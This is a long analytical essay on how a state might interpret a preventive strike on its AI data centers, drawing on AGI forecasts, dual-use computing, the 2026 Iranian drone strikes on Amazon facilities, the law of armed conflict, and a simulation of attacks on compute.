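Unevenness could also work against B. AI research happens on computers and offers many clear measures of success, so AI may automate it before most other work. Progress could then accelerate inside the labs while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is ready for this. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a program can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Chan and colleagues, however, point to an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. A workshop paper is a low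 bar, and neither result is much evidence of what next year's systems will do.

Governments can also remove some of the obstacles. A state that thought its survival was at stake wouldn't test a new cyberweapon as thoroughly as a new drug is tested in clinical trials. The argument that AI's effects will be slow is therefore stronger for the civilian economy than for the military uses that B would fear most.

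### What leaders believe about leads

Even if Fearon is right, leaders have to believe his argument, since they act on what they expect, as Mueller stresses. Mueller cites Japan, whose government started a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse. Mazarr, too, says perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. Weisiger's forecast that AGI is unlikely to cause preventive wars holds only to the extent that policymakers share his conclusions.

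Agreeing about whether leads become decisive would not necessarily help A and B. If both governments think that leads fade, A has little reason to strike. If only A thinks that they become decisive, B's leaders will find A's fear hard to believe and will look for another motive. If both think so, B can understand why A was afraid, but it will also fear that losing a year may mean permanent defeat. A's assurance that it wanted only a year will then be little comfort.

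## What a year of delay is worth to states that expect AGI at different dates

How much B loses from a year's delay depends on when its leaders expect AGI. If they expect it in 2028, the lost year may be the one that mattered most, but if they expect it in 2050, they have decades to make up the time.

Suppose that avoiding subordination to A is worth 100 to B, and that the destroyed hardware is worth 5. Suppose also that a one-year delay makes B lose the race if AGI comes within two years, but costs it only the hardware if AGI comes later. If B's leaders put the chance of AGI within two years at p, their expected loss is

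5 + 100p.

They lose 55 at a 50% chance and 7 at a 2% chance. The physical damage is the same in both cases, so A can't use it to predict how B will react.

The difference affects how much risk of war B will accept in response. Suppose B would lose 1,000 in a war, and a countermove that might start one would completely undo the strike's effects. Leaders who think they have lost 55 should accept up to a 5.5% chance of war to make that move, but leaders who think they have lost 7 should accept no more than 0.7%.

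The figure of 55 holds only if B would otherwise have kept up. If B thought it had only a 40% chance of escaping subordination without the attack, its expected loss from the strike would be 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 25. A state that already expects to fall behind would therefore lose less from a delay than one that is keeping up.

Informed people disagree enough about when AGI will arrive to produce both the high and low figures. In a September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumed in the same volume that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Rapid progress since then has made the longer estimate harder to defend. But part of the disagreement is about what counts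 as AGI, since Brundage's forecast leaves out robots.

### Four combinations of beliefs

| | B expects AGI soon | B expects AGI much later |
|---|---|---|
| **A expects AGI soon** | B understands A's fear, but thinks it may have lost the race | B sees a huge risk taken for a small gain and looks for another motive |
| **A expects AGI much later** | A thinks it has done limited harm, but B reacts as if its future were at stake | A has little reason to strike over AGI, so the quarrel is probably about something else |

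When both states expect AGI soon, A's explanation at least makes sense to B. But B then has 55 to lose, and A probably knew that when it attacked.

If only B expects AGI soon, A can cause a crisis without meaning to. A might strike B's data centers to punish B over another dispute, or to slow its work on military software. A's planners would expect B to respond as if it had lost 7. B's actual loss would be far larger, but B couldn't easily warn them beforehand, because revealing that it expected AGI within two years might itself provoke an attack.

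### When only the striking state expects AGI soon

Now suppose that A expects AGI within two years and B expects it in several decades. If A strikes B's AI program to delay it by a year, B's analysts will think A has risked nuclear war over a technology they don't expect to matter much for a generation. They will look for another motive that justifies the risk. A might be trying to weaken B's economy, for example, or to disrupt its armed forces before attacking one of its allies.

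In the earlier illustration, the attack raised B's belief in a bid for dominance from 30% to 56%, given strike probabilities of 0.6 for a dominance-seeking A and 0.2 for one with limited aims. If B's analysts think AGI is decades away and assume that A agrees, both probabilities should be lower. But the one for limited aims should fall further, because buying a year is now nearly pointless, while damaging B's economy and army still helps a state that wants dominance. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.02, the result is

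(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.68.

B can avoid this mistake without sharing A's forecast, as long as it knows that A's leaders believe it. The best evidence would be what those leaders did before the attack, such as how much they spent, because they had less reason to pretend then. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Spending that much suggests the companies believe in what they are building, but it is weaker evidence of what A's leaders believe, because the money is the companies' own and they could hope to earn it back from AI well short of AGI.

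The attack may also change B's forecast, because B's leaders might infer that A knows something they don't. If they think such a strike is ten times as likely in a world where AGI is near as in one where it is far off, their 2% estimate should rise to about 17%, and their expected loss from 7 to 22. A strike meant to slow AI development could therefore persuade a rival that had felt little urgency to speed up its program.

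### Why A can't simply show its evidence

The obvious remedy is for A to show B why it was afraid, but the most convincing evidence is also the hardest to share.

Some of A's evidence would come from spying on B. A may have intercepted messages in which researchers at one of B's companies describe a system that does their work for them. B's leaders might not know about the system if the company has kept it quiet. But if A reveals the messages, B will find out how A got them and close the leak, and A will lose its best way to check whether B is complying. A could give only a summary, but then B would have to take A's word for it.

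Some of state A's evidence that AGI is near would come from its own laboratories. For example, its best unreleased model may have begun to make discoveries in AI research. To rule out a fake, scientists in rival state B would want to know what the model did, how much compute it used and how its makers trained it, and those details would help them build one like it. Even the result alone would help a state that is behind, because it shows which of many possible research directions is worth funding.

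As a compromise, A could let B's experts set the model hard problems and see only its answers. They would learn what it could do but very little about how it worked. This is probably the best option available, although the experts might suspect that A had people helping behind the scenes. They could also accept the results but reject the forecast, since solving hard problems today doesn't establish when AGI will arrive.

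If the demonstration succeeds, it creates a worse problem. B's leaders now believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, so they put their loss from A's strike at 55. They are less likely to suspect a hidden aim, but they have much more reason to fight. A would have done better to share its evidence before attacking, when B could still have responded by agreeing to limits.

### What Beijing and Washington seem to expect

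Neither government appears to have published an official forecast of when AGI will arrive, so outsiders have to infer one from speeches, plans and spending.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping described an unprecedentedly vigorous period of innovation and asked how people can get along with thinking machines, according to People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also said AI must always stay under human control and opposed putting one country's security above that of others. These remarks are consistent with expecting AGI in three years or in thirty.

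In the August CNAS report, Jacob Stokes used four interpretations of what is happening in China to judge whether and how far it is pursuing AGI. He concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it still matters less there than in Silicon Valley.

Much of the other evidence suggests that Chinese officials are in less of a hurry. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in Chinese practice and policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Americans ask whether every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem means AGI is close. He says that China's political leaders don't start from that conclusion, and that they care about AI more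 than any other technology, but mainly for what it can do for industries such as manufacturing.

This would help explain why the American lead in AI had not done more to destabilize relations, a puzzle that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised at a Washington event in 2025. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and believed what some American labs were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) answers that Chinese policymakers were far more concerned with spreading AI through the economy in the near term. On this account, peace has depended partly on Beijing's disbelief in what American AI companies say.

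That may be changing. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is already a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though Chorzempa called this an outlier's view. Companies' ambitions are only indirect evidence of what the leadership thinks, and a government can make AGI a top priority even if it doesn't expect it until 2040.

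Chinese researchers may also be waiting for different signs of AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes official support for AI in robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. American Affairs reports that many supporters of this approach doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI at all. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks each country imagines a future built on what it already has. China is strong in manufacturing but short of advanced chips, and the United States is the reverse. A software system that improves itself could therefore cause panic in Washington while analysts in Beijing are still waiting for a competent household robot.

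American officials have shown more interest in AGI as a prize, though they don't agree on a date either. The Wire China notes reports that the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Sheehan paraphrases him, fears that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. That fear is about the stakes, and someone could hold it while thinking the danger was ten years off.

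The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the US Capitol in September 2025. The estimates it records for AGI's arrival range from this decade to 10 or 20 years away, and some people think AGI is too distant or too muddled an idea to deserve policymakers' attention. Several participants noted that experts' forecasts had kept getting shorter. Others warned that the two countries' different approaches to AI and limited transparency could increase the risk of miscalculation.

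If these impressions are right, an American strike on China would most closely match the case in which only A expects AGI soon. A Chinese strike on the United States, the scenario on which Delaney's odds are based, would be more likely if Beijing became much more worried than it has seemed so far.

### What RAND's exercises found about time

RAND has tested how people advise a president when they think AGI may be close, in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Each is a two-hour simulated meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. Participants play committee members, and a simulated national security advisor leads the discussion. In late 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 sessions over the previous year, based on nine scenarios.

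The scenario closest to the case of A and B is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two advisers could read the same intelligence and disagree about the response because one meant a clever office assistant by AGI and the other meant a machine that could take over scientific research. Participants also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were technically believable, and they wanted a government that could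 assess such claims quickly. If Washington would struggle to verify a claim by one of its own companies, a rival would find it even harder.

Participants disagreed about how to respond to a short deadline. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

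The exercises are better evidence of how such arguments go than of what causes them. RAND didn't assign beliefs at random, so participants who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to think that time was short. All of them played American officials, in a scenario where no one had bombed American data centers. The results therefore bear more on how A would decide to strike than on how B would interpret the attack.

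### Would agreement about dates calm a crisis?

If mismatched forecasts make a limited strike look sinister, it seems natural to hope that the two governments' forecasts will converge. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) makes a version of this argument. Kreps sees the greatest danger in the time before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Faster progress could be safer if both sides could see it, because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI and give them common expectations. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

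Most of the calming effect comes from transparency. Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's test results, scale of training and other signs of capability, and suggests verifying these by auditing hardware and tracking compute and energy use. Under those conditions, B might well know that A was frightened and why. But Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Moving faster without more openness would leave B just as ignorant of A's fears and give it less time to learn about them.

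Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument has a further gap if the two states don't reach AGI together. The period when state A has it and state B doesn't could be more frightening than uncertainty, especially if B can see exactly what is happening.

The valuation example suggests that the date the two sides agree on matters a great deal. If both agree on a 2% chance of AGI within two years, B would lose only 7 from a strike, and A has little reason to order one. If both agree on 50%, B would lose 55, and A thinks it is running out of time.

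A precise forecast can also concentrate the danger in a short period. Suppose both governments think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. The chance that it comes within two years is 20%, so B would lose 25 if it were struck now. If they instead become certain that AGI will arrive in the eighth year, B would lose only its hardware, worth 5, if it were struck now. But it would lose 105 if it were struck in the seventh year, and both governments would know this years in advance.

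Agreement about AGI's dangers may matter more than agreement about when it will arrive. RAND researchers modeled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing on, although both would do better if both held back. They concluded that incentives would keep favoring speed until states could coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Two governments that both expect AGI next year and see it mainly as a weapon would have strong reason to strike early, but if both also feared losing control of it, they would have a reason to stop together.

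Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which the two governments could use to compare forecasts. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has argued that AI safety should be an important topic between the two countries because neither can manage the most serious risks alone. Comparing forecasts would be easier now, while many officials on both sides still think there is plenty of time.

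## Can AI computing be attacked without attacking the economy and the military?

The data centers that train B's models may also run its banks' software and process its army's satellite images, so a strike on them could disrupt all three. B's leaders would have to deal with that wider damage even if they knew when A expected AGI and accepted that A's fear was sincere. An attack that A meant only to slow AI research could therefore look to B's generals like the start of a general war.

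### One building, several uses

The same advanced AI chip can help train a model one month, answer customers' questions with that model the next, and later sort drone footage for an army. A data center's tenants can also change. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

Even at a frontier AI company, the big training runs use only part of the compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of the research budget for compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If research takes two-thirds of a company's compute and final runs take a fifth of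 that, the final runs account for about 13% of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Their share may have grown since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

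Ordinary cloud computing, in which businesses rent computers over the internet, is an even bigger industry. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending for the year, mostly for new infrastructure, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

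Cloud companies can also move clients' work from one region to another with little interruption, and they don't reveal who their clients are or where each client's work runs, as the British defense think tank RUSI explains in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. So A's analysts can't be sure what a building was doing when A struck it, and B's government may not know at first either.

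Suppose B has a million AI chips, and A destroys 200,000 of them at a campus used only to train models. B can move work among the remaining 800,000 chips, so it has some control over which users lose computing power.

| Thousands of chips | Before the strike | After, if B moves nothing | After, if B protects research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Businesses and households | 500 | 500 | 300 |
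| Armed forces | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If B protects its research, then businesses and households lose 40% of their AI computing, and A gains only the time B needs to move the work. This would give A a reason to also attack the sites that serve customers.

B probably couldn't move that much in practice. Chips that serve customers may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may have no control over the chips that partners such as Amazon and Microsoft use to sell its models. But a government that thought its survival was at stake could order the companies to hand over those chips. B's public would then blame A for the lost services, even though B's own government had decided which ones to cut.

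### The dead zone for arms control

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have limited some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains much of the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. When the uses are hard to tell apart, an agreement needs more intrusive monitoring. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

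| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections and rely more on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: the dead zone |

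Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies this way and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone.

They also put AI in this category in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A network of drones that monitors crops needs only small changes to scout for an army. To check an AI model's purpose, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners used it, which would expose both military and commercial secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn very little about the host country's tanks and aircraft.

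Vaynman and Volpe write about agreements, but both variables also matter in an attack. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, A will find it hard to show that it hit only research. If AI is deeply integrated into B's economy, A will damage much more than research. But A has an advantage over an arms inspector because it doesn't need to separate military AI from civilian AI. It wants to slow the largest training runs, whoever will use the results. Few sites have enough chips for such a run, so A can rule out most sites by size. But A still can't tell from size whether a large site is training a model, running experiments or serving customers.

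### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

According to *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers took place in March 2026. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on February 28. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby.

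Accounts of the timing differ. RUSI says the Bahrain damage occurred on the same morning as the strikes in the Emirates, but The Stack reports that AWS listed a Bahrain site as offline from Monday, March 2. RUSI also says the first drones arrived before sunrise, while AWS, according to 404 Media, put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, and it took nearly 36 hours from its first notice of trouble to confirm that drones were responsible. B's leaders might have to make their first decisions with information no better than this.

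AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up. The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the damaged zones and were also disrupted, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Many customers had prepared for the loss of one zone. The standard recovery plans failed when two were lost at once, as TeleGeography explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

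Lawfare reports that banks, payment platforms and consumer apps went down across the Gulf. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of its UAE zones. Haranas reports that by then most customers had set up again in other regions, but Bahrain was still effectively offline.

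A few damaged buildings therefore disrupted daily life across several countries. But the buildings were part of a general cloud service, and nobody has shown that they were used to train frontier models. Damage to a campus that only trained models would not have knocked banks offline, so the case probably overstates the direct civilian harm from a carefully chosen strike on AI research.

Iranian state television announced that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked Amazon's data centers to "identify" how they supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to the translation in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The Intercept paraphrases the aim as to "highlight" that role. Iran wasn't trying to slow AI research. On March 11 the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed American technology companies' offices and data centers as legitimate targets. Iran's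 military command said its legitimate targets would expand as the fighting became an "infrastructure war", according to NDTV.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, to disrupt or learn about military computing, to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war, or all of these. So even after Iran had publicly explained the attack, informed observers were still considering several motives. This did Iran no harm, since it could gain from being suspected of all of them. But A would need B to reject every motive except the one A had announced.

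On March 5 American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the bombing as a response. According to the digital rights group SMEX, civil society groups reported that one of the data centers had links to the Revolutionary Guards. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. These countries were already bombing one another, so the order of events is weak evidence that one attack caused the next. But by the autumn Russia and Ukraine were also hitting each other's data centers, and B's generals would know all this when considering what A might hit next.

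### When a data center is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a state may attack an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker has to consider how the enemy uses or intends to use that particular building. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough to make the building a military objective, as Just Security explains. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian, so it can't bomb a data center to find out what the data center does.

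Lawyers disagree about whether Iran's strikes on data centers were lawful. Moffet and Travers think the strikes were probably war crimes. They find no public evidence that any army used the sites, and add that a drone can't pick out the military servers in a shared building. ICT4Peace argues in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that a data center supporting military operations can be a lawful target, but that the public record doesn't show that these were. SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all.

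Governments also disagree about attacks on buildings shared by military and civilian users. If an army uses part of a building and that part can't be attacked separately, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective. In their view, the attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count it, and must use a narrower method, such as a cyberattack, when feasible.

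A training site is a harder case than a cloud site. Just Security argues that a data center doesn't become a target merely because a company once used it to train a model that an army now uses. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Intercept asked the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos whether that makes the Indiana site a kind of bomb factory, and he said it depends on what the site is doing at the time of the strike. It could be a target if it is still refining a model that an army is using in combat.

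When A strikes, B's next model hasn't been used by anyone. Future military use counts only if the attacker has reliable evidence that it will happen, according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, and the mere possibility of converting something to military use is not enough. The advantage also has to be military, so A couldn't justify the attack by pointing to B's economic growth or to the pressure it put on B to negotiate. (The United States takes a broader view, which most states reject, that it may attack industries whose revenue sustains an enemy's war.)

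A's best legal argument is therefore that the data centers served B's armed forces or were about to. But A would then be telling B that it had attacked B's military. If A instead insists that it only wanted to slow research, it supports its claim to a limited aim but gives up its best legal defense. A would also have to justify using force in peacetime at all, and Karl Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that preventive war is usually illegal.

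### Keeping training separate

States could reduce the confusion by housing each kind of computing in separate buildings. Moffet and Travers argue that states already have a duty to keep military data centers apart from civilian ones, while UNIDIR treats it as an open question whether the law requires physical separation. Some governments have already done it. The Intercept reports that Microsoft and Amazon run cloud regions that only the Pentagon can use. South Korea built a separate defense data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected, according to Just Security.

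Governments have also created such distinctions without meaning to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stood above ground, where they could carry more. Vaynman and Volpe give this example in Kreps and colleagues and suggest that states could make military AI recognizable by running it on isolated networks or distinct hardware.

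A limited strike would be possible, though, only if B separated frontier training from its other computing, including its army's everyday computing. If B trained its largest models at a few dedicated campuses, A could hit those and spare the banks and the armed forces. B could then be fairly confident that A had not begun a general war. But B would learn much less about whether A wanted dominance in AI, because a state seeking dominance would hit the same campuses.

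In the earlier illustration, B's belief in a bid for dominance was 56% after the strike. Suppose a limited-aims A would confine itself to the training campuses 90% of the time, and an A seeking dominance would do so 60% of the time. Seeing that only the campuses were hit should lower B's estimate to

(0.56 × 0.6) / (0.56 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.9) ≈ 0.46.

A might also have to attack more than the campuses if it wanted the delay to last.

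MAIM's proponents recommend remote sites for data centers because a strike there would cause fewer deaths and blackouts. Developers in the United States already plan to put 67% of new facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to the Modern War Institute. But a remote data center may serve users hundreds of miles away, who would still lose service. B could also infer little about A's aim from a low death toll at a remote site.

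A could instead aim at a single training run, with a cyberattack that corrupted the model and left the rest of the data center working. B would then have more reason to believe A's aims were limited, because A would have passed up the chance to destroy the chips. However, A would gain very little time if B could restart from a saved copy. A would also have to break into B's systems, and B wouldn't know at first whether the intruders could get into its hospitals' or its army's systems too. B might have to shut some of those systems down to check.

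A could ease that fear by showing B how it had got in. A would then lose its access, which a state planning a larger attack would be reluctant to give up, so the disclosure would be real evidence of restraint. However, A would be unable to repeat the attack the same way if B continued its AI program.

### Why B might prefer to mix them

Keeping separate chips for AI research and for customers is expensive, because chips that can't be moved between the two uses sit idle more often. Armies also have reasons to share computing with commercial users. Just Security reports that Israel argues commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips that it couldn't get from state-owned data centers alone.

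If B builds a dedicated training campus, a rival also knows where to strike, and a strike there would do much less harm to bystanders. B might reasonably think this makes an attack more likely. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions the opposite approach, in which a state puts valuable assets near civilians so that an attack on those assets looks more likely to escalate. The law also gives B some reason to do this. On the ICRC's view, civilian servers in a shared building count against an attack, so B gains some protection by mixing them with military ones. The civilian servers would give B no such protection against an attacker that took the American view.

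Even if B did separate its training, it would have to convince A that it wasn't training a frontier model anywhere else. A would want to look inside the sites that serve B's banks and army, which would again raise the problem of exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe hope that leading states and companies will form a kind of cartel to set and enforce standards. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. That gives them a reason to label the AI they sell to armies, but little reason to put their most valuable research in buildings that a rival could attack without much harm to anyone else.

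Even a model trained in a separate building can have both civilian and military uses. B's hospitals, companies and armed forces may all be waiting for the model that a campus is training. A strike that damaged only that campus would still delay an improvement in B's weapons, and B's generals would be right to count the delay as a military loss.

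## Rebuilding, and why one strike may lead to many

B can start rebuilding as soon as the fires are out, whichever data centers A hit. If rebuilding takes only a few months, A will soon have to decide whether to strike again.

### A simulation of attacks on computing

A researcher whom Delaney mentored released a simulation in 2026 meant to measure the delay. Its results are awkward for MAIM, but it was not meant as an attack, since Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the defense of MAIM, gave feedback on it.

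The simulation's target is the effective compute a developer would need to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. The author took the growth of the world's AI chips from a published forecast, and used Epoch AI's data on large computing sites to estimate each country's share and how it is spread among sites. Data on China are sparse. The author started from an estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI compute, then lowered it to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that chips would become harder to import, smuggle and rent remotely. Another group's model of software progress estimates how compute leads to better algorithms, since labs need compute to run experiments and, increasingly, AI researchers. The author then removed some of a country's compute and measured how much later the country would reach the target.

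| Level of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centers, even if 90% of existing compute is lost. The best case for hitting the supply chain is nearly ten times longer, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both at once | Not much longer at best, but a late attack loses less of its effect |
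| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | Much the longest delay |

The author roughly estimates that extensive attacks would gain one to five years. None of the simulated attacks in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years.

A's attack on chip production slows B most when B has few chips, but at that stage A has little evidence that B is close to anything dangerous. By the time the evidence is good, B has already installed most of the chips it needs. The most effective strike therefore comes when B has done the least to provoke it, and B would find it very hard to see that strike as self-defense.

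A multiyear delay would also take attacks on at least several dozen sites, fewer than the hundreds Mazarr had in mind, but B's generals would still see explosions all over the country in one night. The author thinks a Chinese first strike on the United States would be almost infeasible. China would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them, and it depends so heavily on Nvidia's chips that it would damage its own supply. Delaney's 60% credence that Chinese attacks would gain six months therefore seems too high, unless quieter sabotage works much better than bombing.

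### Why the damage washes out

Simple arithmetic shows why destroying 90% of a country's compute gains so little. Suppose B has 100 units of compute and plans to double that every year. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the simulation.) A destroys 90 units, and B sticks to its construction schedule, adding 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third.

| Years after the strike | B's planned compute | B's actual compute | How far B is behind schedule |
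|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

B can never replace the lost 90 units, but they soon stop mattering much. Its program would be further behind than its hardware, because B also lost the research it would have done in the meantime. If A instead keeps destroying 90% of everything B adds, B stays 40 months behind for as long as the attacks continue.

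B can also make better use of the compute that survives. In the simulation, serving customers initially takes 37% of the leading company's compute. After an attack, the government can give that company 90% of the country's remaining compute, all for research. Suppose B had 100 units of compute before the strike and its leading company held 20 of them, using about 13 for research. If A destroys 60 units, the company ends up with 36 for research, almost three times as many as before. A would have to destroy more than 86 units to leave the company with less research compute than it had before the strike.

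In the simulation, concentrating compute on this scale nearly offsets the effect of a medium attack. After some of the weaker attacks, the leading lab has more compute than it would have had if nobody had attacked. The simulation probably favors B too much, because B couldn't switch every chip to training. But even partial concentration would be bad for A, because its strike would have turned several competing companies into one state project with a military reason to hurry. A's analysts might well take that project as proof that B wanted dominance all along.

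### How much the simulation can show

The most important assumption is that B finds the money to keep to its original schedule. The author accepts that attacks would frighten investors and insurers, but thinks a government might pay for data centers that a rival considered worth bombing. In the illustration, B would be two months behind after three years if it built everything it had planned, but about 14 months behind if it could afford only half.

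B would need power as well as money to rebuild, and the time it takes to get power matters most for new data centers, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). B would therefore be tempted to rebuild at sites that already have power, where A knows to look. Amazon's slow recovery from Iran's attacks in the Gulf suggests that rebuilding can take a long time, though Amazon, unlike B, wasn't in a race.

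The simulation covers only the destruction of compute. It leaves out attacks on people and doesn't estimate the effects of cyberattacks or sanctions. The author says nobody knows how well those would work, and that they might deter a rival even if bombing didn't. The three-year limit depends on an intelligence explosion that steadily reduces how much hardware B needs. Without one, the delays could last longer.

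Most of these omissions make the simulated delays look too short, so the three-year figure deserves little weight. The conclusion that the effects of one strike wear off is more reliable, because it requires only that B keeps adding compute and that each year's additions are large compared with what it lost.

### A standing claim to a veto

If A wants denial rather than just a year's delay, it has to keep watching and striking. In practice A would be claiming a veto over B's development for as long as the danger lasted, even if nobody in A's government had ever put it that way. B's leaders would be asking whether they could ever again build a large data center without A's permission, rather than judging the damage from a single night.

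Every rebuilt site would therefore be a test of A's aims. In the earlier illustration, B put the chance that A sought dominance at 56% after the first strike. Suppose an A seeking dominance would hit the rebuilt sites 90% of the time, and an A with limited aims would do so half the time. A second strike raises B's estimate to 70%, and a third raises it to 81%. If A instead leaves the rebuilt sites alone after the first strike, the estimate falls to about 20%. Few other actions by A would give B as much evidence of its aims, and A can show this restraint without admitting inspectors, though it must give up whatever further delay it wanted.

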